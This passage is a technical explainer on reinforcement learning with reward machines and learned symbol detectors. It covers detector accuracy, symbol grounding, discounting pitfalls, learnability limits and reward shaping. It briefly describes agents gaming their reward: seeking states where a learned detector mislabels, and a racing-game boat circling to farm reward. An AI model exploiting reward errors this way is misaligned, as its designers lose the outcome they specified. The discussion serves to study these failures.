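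The recordings should include failures. Li and colleagues deliberately recorded the robot failing to grip a box, dropping one while moving it, and pulling a drawer past its limit. They also threw a box off the table, which no task requires. If the recordings contained only successful lifts, "the gripper is closed around the box" and "the box is lifted" would be true at almost the same moments, and the network could learn the first instead of the second. An agent that is still learning makes many mistakes, so it will often close the gripper around the box without lifting it.

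When an event is rare, a training batch may contain no examples of it. Li and colleagues update their labelling network on 256 recorded steps at a time. If a proposition is true in 0.5% of the steps, a batch contains 1.3 positive examples on average, and 28% of batches contain none. The best remedy is usually to record the event more often, as they did by driving the robot by hand. Sampling the positive steps more often, or giving them more weight in the loss, can also help, but it distorts the probabilities. With a weight of 50, a state with a true probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of about 0.85, so the detector will label the proposition true in many states where it is far more likely to be false. The cut-off then has to be reset using data in which the event occurs at its natural frequency.

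The number of positive steps can also overstate how much the network can learn. In the DrawerWorld task of holding the red box for as long as possible, the recordings have an average return of 41.7. If each step of holding earns 1, the dataset contains about 14,600 steps with the red box lifted. One recording accounts for 736 of them, and most of those steps look alike, so the number of separate lifts is a better guide.

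### Why 99% accuracy can be worthless

Suppose a test set has 10,000 steps and the box is lifted in 100 of them. A detector that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time, but an agent that relies on it will never receive a reward for lifting the box. The problem can be detected by also measuring recall, the share of true cases that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its "yes" outputs that are correct.

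| Detector | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% | undefined | 0% |
| Says "yes" too easily | 90 | 10 | 90 | 99% | 50% | 90% |
| Good | 95 | 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

The detector in the second row is also 99% accurate, and its recall looks respectable, but it raises a false alarm in 0.9% of the steps in which the box is not lifted. If these errors were independent, 99% of 500-step episodes would contain at least one, and a single false alarm is enough to move the reward machine forward. Even the good detector would raise a false alarm in about 22% of such episodes. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer episodes would be affected, but the example shows why each proposition needs its own precision and recall figures, since an average over eleven propositions can look good even when one detector is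 useless.

These measures describe the detector only on states like the recorded ones. During training the agent will reach other states, and it may learn to seek out those where the detector is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compare the agent's own rewards with the true ones throughout training, which tests the labelling function on the states the agent visits.

### Does the hand-written code come back through the dataset?

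Li and colleagues labelled both datasets with hand-written code, so one could fairly object that their method doesn't remove the need for such code. Anyone who has that code could run it during training instead of learning what the symbols mean.

Li and colleagues suggest using human annotators or self-supervised learning instead, but they haven't tested this, and neither have the two works they cite for it. One collected people's judgements of text summaries, and the other trained an image model called CLIP on captioned pictures. No experiment seems to have trained such an agent on propositions labelled by people yet. Vision-language models could also supply the labels, but the method would then depend on a large pretrained model again.

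Human labelling would probably work for a dataset as small as DrawerWorld's. Propositions change rarely, so an annotator watching a video could mark when each lift starts and ends instead of labelling every step. At five minutes per recording, 350 recordings would take about 29 hours. The labels would be less accurate than those in the experiments, though. The researchers used the same code to label the data and to determine what was true when scoring the agent, so their labels contained no errors. People would disagree about how far a box must be off the table to count as lifted, and they would miss short events.

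The objection is also weaker when the code can run only during data collection. A laboratory could track the boxes with motion-capture cameras for one week of recording, label all the data automatically, and then train robots that have only an ordinary camera. Hand-written code would still produce the labels, but the robots would need neither the code nor the tracking equipment afterwards.

### Learning the symbols from rewards

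Some methods need no labels because the agent receives rewards from outside and infers from them what the symbols mean. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) assumes that the agent knows the automaton for its task but cannot recognise any of the symbols. The test environment is a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent observes either a pair of coordinates or a 64 × 64 colour image. There are five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell, and exactly one is true at each step.

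A neural network, the grounder, gives each symbol $x$ a probability $p_t(x)$ at step $t$. The machine state then becomes a list of probabilities $q_t$, one for each state of the automaton, and the method updates it with

$$q_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\, q_{t-1} M_x ,$$

where the matrix $M_x$ describes the automaton's moves on symbol $x$. From $q_t$ follows a prediction of the reward, and training reduces the cross-entropy between this prediction and the reward that the agent received. For example, suppose the automaton is certainly in its first state, only the pickaxe leads to the second, and the grounder gives the current image a 0.2 probability of showing the agent at the pickaxe. If the agent now receives the reward that belongs to the second state, the loss is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$. The way to lower it is to raise the pickaxe's probability for this image.

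The agent alternates between collecting episodes and retraining the grounder on them. In the experiments, it earned almost as much reward as an agent given the correct labels, especially when it saw coordinates. It usually earned far more than an agent with a recurrent network, which has to learn from experience what to remember.

However, Umili and colleagues did not give the reward only at the end of an episode. In one task, the agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. With only a final reward, the grounder would learn nothing from a failed episode, and from a successful one it would learn only that the last cell held one of the three items. They therefore used a reward that rises each time the agent gets closer to finishing. Computing this reward requires something in the environment that already recognises pickaxes and doors. The method therefore still depends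 on the true labelling function, as the dataset from Li and colleagues did, but here the function has to run throughout training.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows the automaton. The method learns the transitions and the grounder together from observations and rewards. In the same environments, it generally did better than recurrent networks. The gains were largest on tasks that include something to avoid, since a violation brings an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the experiments gave the method the correct number of symbols, which Dewidar and Umili consider unrealistic for many real problems.

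Learning everything also makes specifications harder to write, because the learned symbols have no names. Symbol 3 may respond to lava, but nothing connects it to the word "lava", so a person would have to inspect the symbols before using them in a new task.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) starts instead from a model that already predicts the propositions, though imperfectly. It too assumes that the agent receives the true rewards during training, but the trained policy can run without them.

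### When several meanings fit the same rewards

An agent that learns symbols from rewards can get every reward right while giving the symbols the wrong meanings. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a car learns from the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Since both lead to the same action, the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. Accuracy on this task doesn't reveal the error, which becomes dangerous when the rule changes. If a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, it will drive at people it has classified as red lights.

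In the three-item task, 24 mappings fit the data equally well, however much is recorded, and only one is correct. Because the order doesn't matter, the names of the pickaxe, the lava and the door can be assigned in any of $3! = 6$ ways without changing the rewards. The gem and the empty cell are irrelevant to the task, so each can be labelled as either one, which multiplies the count by 4. Requiring the three items in a fixed order would leave 4 mappings. Also penalizing the agent for touching the gem would distinguish the gem from the empty cell and leave only the correct mapping.

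Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts the mappings that fit a given task. With five symbols there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible mappings. For tasks with items to visit, some in a fixed order, an average of about 27 mappings fit, including the correct one. For tasks that also had items to avoid, the average was 6. The algorithm takes under a second, while checking every mapping takes about seven minutes, so it is practical to run before training.

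A shortcut does no harm if the agent only performs the task it was trained on, since all the surviving mappings give the same rewards there. Shortcuts matter in Li and colleagues' setting, where a person may later use the same symbols in any specification. A labelled dataset avoids this ambiguity because each proposition has its own label. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without such labels, which are often unavailable.

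Training on many tasks at once also helps, because a wrong meaning that fits one task will usually fail on another. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train a single grounder on 10,000 LTL formulas. The reward is 1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise, so this method does work with sparse rewards. In a Minecraft-like grid, the grounder converged within the first 5% of training. In FlatWorld, where the agent moves continuously among coloured zones, the grounder's accuracy passed 95%, even on avoidance tasks that no agent in the comparison learned to solve. On the other tasks, most of the remaining errors came from misjudging whether the agent was close enough to a zone.

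They also moved the items to new places in every episode. With a fixed layout, the grounder could have memorised one picture per symbol, as could one trained on a labelled dataset recorded in a single arrangement. The method needs an outside judge that can score 10,000 different tasks correctly. Anyone who has such a judge could probably label a dataset too, and each label would carry more information than one reward at the end of an episode.

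### Testing the observation directly

The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider have no propositions to ground. Each edge carries a formula about the observation itself, written in linear arithmetic. In their gridworld, the robot must visit two offices in order and then return to its starting point. An edge can test $5 \leq x < 6 \wedge 5 \leq y < 6$ instead of using the proposition "the robot is in the first office". If a person writes the whole machine, training proceeds exactly as with an ordinary reward machine and correct labels. In the experiments, both kinds of machine gave identical results with the same random seed.

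A second algorithm learns the machine from outside rewards. It starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent until the machine predicts a wrong reward. It then stores that trajectory as a counterexample and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far. The user can supply the possible formulas, or only a template that puts an interval around each number in the observation, with limits that the solver finds. On a grid with whole-number positions, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one on every possible trajectory. In the continuous version, the solver placed the edges of an office within about 0.002 of their true positions.

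This approach would suit DrawerWorld well. The robot there observes the positions of the boxes as numbers, so "the red box is lifted" is an inequality about height, and nobody would have to record or label 350 trajectories. The approach is more awkward in GeoGrid, but a person could still write $R$ as a formula with 64 alternatives, one for each cell that might hold both the agent and a red object. A learned labelling function is most useful for camera images, where writing such formulas is impractical, but the experiments by Li and colleagues did not include camera images.

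## Computing a reward from the specification

With a reward machine and a learned labelling function $\hat{L}$, the agent can compute its own reward after every action. Li and colleagues do this in a short loop. At the start of an episode, the agent observes the environment state $s$ and sets the machine state $u$ to $u_0$. It then repeats these steps until the machine reaches a terminal state:

1. Choose an action $a$ from the policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$.
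2. Take the action and observe the new state $s'$.
3. Label the new state: $\hat\omega = \hat{L}(s')$.
4. Look up the next machine state $u' = \delta_u(u, \hat\omega)$ and the reward $r = \delta_r(u, \hat\omega)$.
5. Use the transition $\langle s, u, a, r, s', u' \rangle$ to update the policy.
6. Replace $s$ with $s'$ and $u$ with $u'$.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the update in step 5. In the GeoGrid experiments, the agent collects 16,000 steps before each update instead of updating after every action.

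The machine never reads the label of the starting state, so an agent that starts on the red triangle gets no credit for it. Some tasks, such as repeating a sequence forever, have no terminal machine state, so in practice the loop also needs a time limit. The labels enter the machine as true or false, so a proposition with an estimated probability of 0.51 has the same effect as one with 0.99.

### One episode, step by step

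In one GeoGrid task, the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. Suppose one column of the grid contains, from bottom to top, the red triangle, the blue circle, an empty cell and the green triangle. The agent starts just left of the red triangle.

| Step | Action | New cell | Learned labels | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
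| 1 | right | red triangle | $R, \triangle$ | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | up | blue circle | $B, \bigcirc$ | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | up | empty | none | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | up | green triangle | $G, \triangle$ | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 5 | down | empty | none | $u_2 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 6 | down | blue circle | $B, \bigcirc$ | $u_2 \to u_3$ | 1 |

At step 6 the agent moves down from the empty cell to the blue circle and receives a reward of 1. If it had made the same move right after step 3, it would have received 0, because it had not yet visited a green object. The environment looks the same in both cases, so the reward depends on the history and not only on the current state and action.

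The best action depends on the history too. In the same cell, the agent should go up after step 3 but down after step 5. A policy given only the grid would have to treat both situations alike. The agent could still finish by leaving the green triangle sideways and looping round to the blue circle, but this takes five steps from the empty cell instead of three, and a narrow corridor would leave no room for the detour.

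### Adding the machine state

The solution is to treat the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ as the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this gives an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities

$$P'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward now depends only on $u$ and $s'$, and every policy has the same expected discounted return as before. Since $u$ contains everything about the past that affects future rewards, an agent using a policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ can do as well as one using the full history. This adds little to the network. In GeoGrid, the policy network computes 2,048 numbers from the image and receives one extra input for each machine state, or ten for the largest task.

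The agent doesn't need the true machine state to train. In the surrogate task, the machine state is by definition whatever $\hat{L}$ produces, so the agent knows it exactly and standard algorithms apply unmodified. Labelling errors can still do harm after training, because the agent keeps using $\hat{L}$ to track its progress. A single wrong label can make a well-trained policy move on to the next subgoal too early.

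An agent that has the whole machine can also compute rewards for machine states it was not in. Step 2 of the episode earned 0 in machine state $u_1$, but the agent can work out that the same move would have earned 1 in $u_2$, and learn from both. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, generate experience this way for every machine state. This extra experience clearly sped up learning in four of their five test tasks.

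### How far perceived and actual returns can differ

The perceived return is the total reward computed from the agent's own labels, and the actual return is the total computed from the true labels. Training raises the perceived return, but the person who wrote the specification cares about the actual return. Li and colleagues prove nothing about the difference between the two, but a simple bound follows from the definitions.

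Run a fixed policy and score every episode twice, once with $\hat{L}$ and once with $L^*$. Call the two returns $\hat{G}$ and $G$. Suppose the labels agree along the whole episode with probability at least $1 - e$. In those episodes the machine passes through the same states under both labellings, so $\hat{G} = G$. In the remaining episodes, both returns still lie between the lowest possible return $G_{\min}$ and the highest, $G_{\max}$, so they differ by at most $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$. Averaging over all episodes gives

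$$\big|\, \mathbb{E}[\hat{G}] - \mathbb{E}[G] \,\big| \;\leq\; e \,(G_{\max} - G_{\min}).$$

For the three-triangle task, returns lie between 0 and 1. If $e = 0.05$ and the perceived return averages 0.95, the actual return averages at least 0.90. When touching a triangle subtracts 1 from the return, the range and the possible gap both double. The bound is much weaker for tasks with large returns. In the task of holding the red box, the trained robot averaged 1,538, so the gap could exceed 15 even with $e = 0.01$.

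Since $e$ is defined over whole episodes, it tends to grow with their length, as does the risk of a false alarm. If the chance of a disagreement is at most $q$ at each step, then $e \leq Tq$ for an episode of $T$ steps. The true gap is usually smaller, because many disagreements have no effect. In the episode above, the machine required only a green object, so mistaking the green triangle for a green circle would have changed nothing.

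The value of $e$ must hold for the final policy, and a low error rate on the grounding dataset doesn't ensure this. Suppose $\hat{L}$ is wrong only in a situation that occurs in one recorded episode in a thousand. For the policy that made the recordings, $e$ is 0.001. If the wrong label earns a reward, training will encourage the policy to enter that situation. If the trained policy enters it in every episode, $e$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Estimating $e$ for the final policy requires true labels on new episodes from that policy.

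A small gap also does not mean that the policy is any good. If $\hat{L}$ never detects a red object, the agent may learn to wander among empty cells, where all the labels are correct and both returns are zero. To compare the agent with the best possible policy $\pi^*$ for the true task, the labels must be reliable for $\pi^*$ as well. If $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the surrogate task, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[G] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[G] - (e_{\hat\pi} + e_{\pi^*})(G_{\max} - G_{\min}).$$

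This follows from applying the first bound twice. The perceived return of $\pi^*$ falls below its actual return by at most $e_{\pi^*}$ times the range. The perceived return of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, and the actual return of $\hat\pi$ falls below its perceived return by at most $e_{\hat\pi}$ times the range. False alarms mostly raise $e_{\hat\pi}$, because the agent learns to use them. Missed events mostly raise $e_{\pi^*}$, which is harder to measure because $\pi^*$ is unknown.

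### When maximizing reward maximizes the chance of success

Even with perfect labels, the reward can still lead to behaviour that the writer did not want. Often the writer wants the agent to maximize the probability of completing the task. A reward preserves this goal if every policy that maximizes expected return also maximizes the probability of success. Without discounting, a single reward of 1 for completing the task meets this condition, because the expected return equals the probability of success.

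Adding a penalty can make the agent prefer a policy that succeeds less often. With the penalty of −100 considered earlier for touching a triangle, an agent that could finish 98% of the time would get a higher expected reward by staying put. Even a penalty of 1 can have this effect if the less successful policy touches fewer triangles.

Discounting causes trouble even with a single reward. Suppose the agent can take a safe route that certainly succeeds after 50 steps, or a gamble that succeeds after one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. With a discount factor of 0.97, their values are

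$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.97 = 0.485 ,$$

so the agent takes the gamble. It would choose the safe route only if that took 23 steps or fewer. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 fixes this example, since the safe route is then worth 0.61 and the gamble 0.495, but the agent would gamble again if the safe route took 70 steps.

Li and colleagues train their GeoGrid agent with a discount factor of 0.97 but score it without discounting, so the agent optimizes a slightly different quantity from the one they report. This probably matters little in GeoGrid, where every cell is within 14 moves of every other and the agent seldom has to trade safety for speed. It could matter more for a robot that can save time by throwing a box instead of carrying it carefully.

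### Tasks that never end

The problem is worse for specifications about infinite behaviour, such as "visit the charger again and again, forever" ($\Box\Diamond\, charger$). No finite episode can show that the agent has satisfied this formula, so there is no point at which to give a final reward. The usual approach is to translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts the infinite runs that visit an accepting state infinitely often. The agent receives a reward each time it visits an accepting state.

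Some formulas also require the agent to make a commitment. For "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", the automaton starts in a waiting state, and the agent has an extra action that moves the automaton to an accepting state without doing anything in the environment. By taking this action, the agent commits to staying in the yellow zone from then on. If the agent ever leaves the zone after that, the automaton moves to a failure state it cannot leave.

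*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses an automaton with several sets of accepting states, and the agent must keep visiting each set. A robot that patrols rooms $A$ and $B$ gets a reward for entering $A$, but must then enter $B$ before it can earn another reward for $A$, so it can't collect rewards by staying in one room. For a large class of formulas, these automata are also exponentially smaller than an older deterministic kind, which speeds up learning because the agent has fewer combinations of environment state and automaton state to explore.

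Their main theorem states that, for some discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximizes the expected return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. They note that such guarantees do not carry over to neural networks. The kind of discounting matters as well, as an example from Voloshin and colleagues makes clear. One action certainly leads to a loop that visits an accepting state at every second step. Another leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. With an ordinary discount factor, the two actions are worth

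$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{1 - \gamma} .$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, these are about 50 and 60, so the agent accepts a 40% risk of failure to visit the accepting state more often. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the agent takes this risk whenever $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$, and this threshold falls towards one half as $\gamma$ rises.

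The theorem therefore seems to need a different discount. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest one that Voloshin and colleagues call eventual discounting, which applies only at steps where the agent receives a reward. With a reward of 1 per visit, every run that keeps visiting accepting states is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the gaps. The two actions above are now worth 100 and 60, so the agent chooses the safe one. It would also choose the certain success after 50 steps over the quick gamble. The disadvantage is that the agent no longer gains anything by reaching accepting states sooner.

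### What no reward can guarantee

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no reward machine can preserve the probability of success with ordinary discounting, even for the simple goal of reaching a state once. In their example, the agent can take a quick option that may fail, or enter a waiting room from which it has a small chance of moving on to the goal at each step. Waiting is certain to succeed eventually. But if the chance is 1% per step and the reward at the goal is 1, waiting is worth only 0.24 with a discount factor of 0.97.

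Rewarding the agent for waiting does not solve the problem. If the waiting room had no exit, waiting would never succeed, so the rewards must make it worth less than a quick option that nearly always reaches the goal. Because distant rewards count for almost nothing, a room with a tiny chance of exit earns almost the same return as a room with none. The agent will therefore reject that room too, even though waiting there always succeeds eventually. The designer must fix the rewards without knowing the chance of exit, so no choice of rewards is right in every case. The proof holds for any fixed discount factor and covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

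Averaging rewards over the long run instead of discounting them solves this part of the problem. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 if not, so its expected value is the probability of success. For a constraint such as "never touch a triangle", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation.

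But average reward fails for "again and again, forever". If each visit to the charger earns a reward of 1, a robot that reliably visits at every tenth step averages 0.1. A robot that visits at every second step, but has a 50% chance of breaking down at the start, averages 0.25, so the average favors the less reliable robot. A machine with more states could allow longer gaps between visits, but Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine over the propositions fails in some environment. In 2021 they left open whether a machine designed for one particular environment's states could succeed.

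### What no amount of practice can guarantee

Other results concern how much experience the agent needs, whatever reward it uses. The usual standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the agent to have a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of steps that may depend on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards in finite environments. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula can have such an algorithm only if a fixed number of initial steps always decides whether the formula is true.

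Even "eventually reach $h$" fails this test, because an agent that has not yet reached $h$ may still do so later. Their example has two actions. One leads to $h$ with probability $p$, the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In a twin environment the actions are swapped. Until the agent has left its starting state at least once, it can only guess which action is the good one. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong half the time. To keep the probability of a wrong policy below $\delta$, the agent needs

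$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 attempts if $p = 0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown, no fixed number of attempts is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on this example with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed rose sharply as $p$ fell.

Alur and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for formulas requiring that something never happen. A robot standing on a ledge can stay there safely forever if its chance of falling is exactly zero. If the chance is one in a million per step, it is certain to fall eventually, but 10,000 steps of testing would include a fall only about 1% of the time. A tiny error in the agent's estimate can therefore change the probability of success from 1 to 0. Discounted returns are less sensitive to such errors, because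 with a discount factor of 0.97 the next hundred or so steps account for nearly all of the return, and a fall within those steps is very unlikely.

### Ways around the results

Eventual discounting does not escape these limits, as Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge. What they offer instead is a bound on how much it can cost. If $\pi_\gamma$ is the best policy under eventual discounting, its probability of satisfying the formula is at most

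$$2 \log(1/\gamma) \cdot \sup_\pi O_\pi$$

below the best achievable. $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits that policy $\pi$ makes in runs that eventually fail. Such runs are the source of the error, since the agent collects rewards for good behaviour before the failure.

A patrol policy with a 1% chance of crashing on each lap completes 99 laps on average before it crashes, so $O_\pi = 99$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is about 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If no other policy has a higher $O_\pi$, limiting the loss to 5 percentage points requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.99975. A safer but still imperfect policy would have a higher $O_\pi$, and the designer usually doesn't know these numbers in advance. Alur and colleagues found the same weakness in other schemes that work for parameters close enough to 1, because how close they must be depends on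 the unknown transition probabilities.

In a finite environment, $O_\pi$ always has a finite maximum. With infinitely many possible policies it may not, because some policies can behave well for arbitrarily long before failing. Voloshin and colleagues argue that computers have finite precision, so they can represent only finitely many policies. This makes the bound finite, but not small enough to be useful. Their better argument is that a policy that fails only after an enormous number of laps is hard to tell apart from a perfect one. The difference hardly matters for a robot that will be in service for five years.

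Yang and colleagues list other ways to address the problem. An algorithm can report how close its policy is to optimal, though the report may not be useful. The designer can also supply knowledge about the environment. For instance, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 161 attempts satisfy the lower bound in the paper's two-action example.

The simplest option is to set a deadline. The first 100 steps always determine whether the agent has satisfied "Reach the three triangles in order within 100 steps", so a PAC algorithm exists for this formula in a finite environment. The agent also needs to know how many steps are left, because the best action may depend on it. For example, it should take the safe 50-step route if 60 steps remain, but if 10 remain, the gamble is its only chance of success.

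## Giving the agent a signal before it reaches a subgoal

The results so far concern which policy a reward favours, so they don't help an agent that never receives a reward. Suppose the task is to lift the red box in DrawerWorld. The gripper has to move over the box, go down, close and come up again, but an untrained policy moves it almost at random. If random motion got each of these four stages right one time in a hundred, it would lift the box once in 100 million tries. The robot's training runs in Li and colleagues last only 15 to 20 million steps. Every episode would probably end with a return of zero, and the learning algorithm would have no signal to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

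Li and colleagues call this propositional sparsity, meaning that random behaviour almost never changes the truth of the relevant propositions. GeoGrid's rewards are rare too, but a random walk there occasionally completes the three-triangle sequence, so the agent has some successes to learn from. In DrawerWorld, even a reward for each completed stage would not help, because the robot never completes the first one. Without an extra signal, it learned none of its three tasks.

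### Potential-based shaping

A small reward for getting closer to a subgoal gives the agent an earlier signal, but it can easily draw the agent away from the task. If the agent earns 0.1 for each step towards the box and loses nothing for steps away from it, the agent can collect reward forever by going back and forth, much as the boat in the racing game did by circling its lagoon.

Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the agent for retreating. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which estimates how promising each situation is. Writing $x_t = \langle s_t, u_t \rangle$ for the environment state and machine state together, the agent trains on the reward

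$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(x_t) - \Phi(x_{t-1}).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change leaves the set of best policies as it was, whatever $\Phi$ is. The reason is that the extra terms cancel. Over three steps they add up to

$$\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(x_1) - \Phi(x_0)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(x_2) - \Phi(x_1)\big) + \gamma^3\big(\gamma\Phi(x_3) - \Phi(x_2)\big) = \gamma^4\Phi(x_3) - \gamma\Phi(x_0),$$

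and over $T$ steps to $\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(x_T) - \gamma\Phi(x_0)$. If the potential is zero in terminal states, the first term disappears when the episode ends. In an endless episode it shrinks to nothing. Only $-\gamma\Phi(x_0)$ remains, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (A time limit can break this slightly, because an episode may stop in a state whose potential isn't zero.)

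Camacho and colleagues compute a potential from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as an environment in which every edge is an action that always works, and find the value of each state. In their coffee-delivery task with a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.9 before the agent has the coffee, 1 once it has it, and 0 after delivery or failure. They use the negative of these values as the potential, with strange results. The agent receives 0.9 for stepping on a decoration, which ruins the task. Wandering forever without coffee gives the same discounted total, since the agent receives 0.09 per step and $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. Fetching the coffee on the first step and delivering it on the second gives 1.8, up from 0.9. All three totals are exactly 0.9 higher than they would be without the potential, as the theorem requires.

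The paper says that the negative sign encourages progress, but by its own numbers picking up the coffee earns 0 while wandering earns 0.09, so it isn't obvious why the method sped up learning in two gridworlds. It didn't speed up learning in WaterWorld, the only test with a neural network. A potential of this kind also depends only on the machine state, so its value is the same whether a gripper is touching the box or is at the other end of the table.

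### Building a potential from the specification

Li and colleagues build a potential, $\Phi(s, u)$, that can give the agent a signal before it reaches a subgoal. It estimates the best return the agent could get from environment state $s$ and machine state $u$.

The method first gives each machine state a rough value that ignores where the agent is, by repeating

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} \gamma_{RM}\big(r + v(u')\big)$$

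until the values settle. The machine discount $\gamma_{RM}$ accounts for the time an edge takes. In GeoGrid it is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.737$, as if every subgoal took ten steps, and in DrawerWorld it is $0.9975^{400} \approx 0.37$. In the three-triangle task, the last edge pays 1, so $v(u_2) = 0.737$. Working backwards, $v(u_1) = 0.737^2 \approx 0.544$ and $v(u_0) = 0.737^3 \approx 0.401$.

Next, the agent needs to know how close it is to satisfying the condition on an edge. There are far too many possible conditions to learn a value function for each, so the agent learns one only for each proposition and each negation. Li and colleagues call these primitive value functions. GeoGrid needs 10 of them and DrawerWorld 22, and a single network outputs them all. The primitive value function for $x$ is

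$$V_{\Diamond x}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^K\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of steps until $x$ becomes true under the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible. If the agent can certainly reach a red object in five steps, $V_{\Diamond R}(s) = 0.97^5 \approx 0.859$. If it can never reach one, the value is 0.

The agent learns these functions offline, from the grounding dataset, before it sees any specification. In GeoGrid it uses fitted Q-iteration. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, the network adjusts its estimate $Q_x(s,a)$ towards 1 if $x$ is true in $s'$, and otherwise towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q_x(s', a')$. High values spread outwards from the red objects, one cell at a time. Random recordings are good enough for this because the target assumes the best next action, whatever the recorded agent did next. (Counted this way, a cell one step from a red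 object is worth 1 instead of 0.97. The examples below use $\gamma^k$ for a distance of $k$ steps.)

In DrawerWorld, the network predicts how soon $x$ became true in the recording. If the box left the table 100 steps later, the target is $0.9975^{100} \approx 0.78$, and if it never did, the target is 0. A more advanced offline method did worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. The simpler method measures how soon the human operator lifted the box, not how soon a skilled robot could. If the operator later lifted it in only half of the recordings that pass through similar states, the estimate is about 0.39 instead of 0.78. This is probably acceptable for shaping, since the estimate should still rise as the gripper approaches the box.

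To get from propositions to conditions, the method borrows two rules from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. Any condition can take the form of an "or" of several "and" clauses. An "and" gets the minimum of its parts and an "or" gets the maximum:

$$V_{\Diamond(l_1 \wedge \dots \wedge l_k)}(s) \approx \min_i V_{\Diamond l_i}(s), \qquad V_{\Diamond(\xi_1 \vee \dots \vee \xi_k)}(s) \approx \max_i V_{\Diamond \xi_i}(s).$$

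Finally, the method looks at every edge that leaves the current machine state and takes the most promising one:

$$\Phi(s, u) = \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} V_{\Diamond\varphi}(s)\,\big(r + \gamma v(u')\big).$$

The product comes from discounting. If the agent follows the edge after $K$ steps, it receives $r$ and moves to a machine state with value $v(u')$, and both $r$ and $v(u')$ are discounted by $\gamma^K$. The average of $\gamma^K$ is $V_{\Diamond\varphi}(s)$.

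Some machines also pay a reward on every step in which they stay in the same state. If that reward is $r_{u,u}$ and the agent stays for $K$ steps, it collects $r_{u,u}(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}) = r_{u,u}(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$ before it leaves. The corrected formula is

$$\Phi(s, u) = \max_{\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle} \left[ r_{u,u}\,\frac{1 - V_{\Diamond\varphi}(s)}{1-\gamma} + V_{\Diamond\varphi}(s)\big(r + \gamma v(u')\big) \right],$$

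where the maximum now covers only edges to other machine states. The values of the machine states need the same correction:

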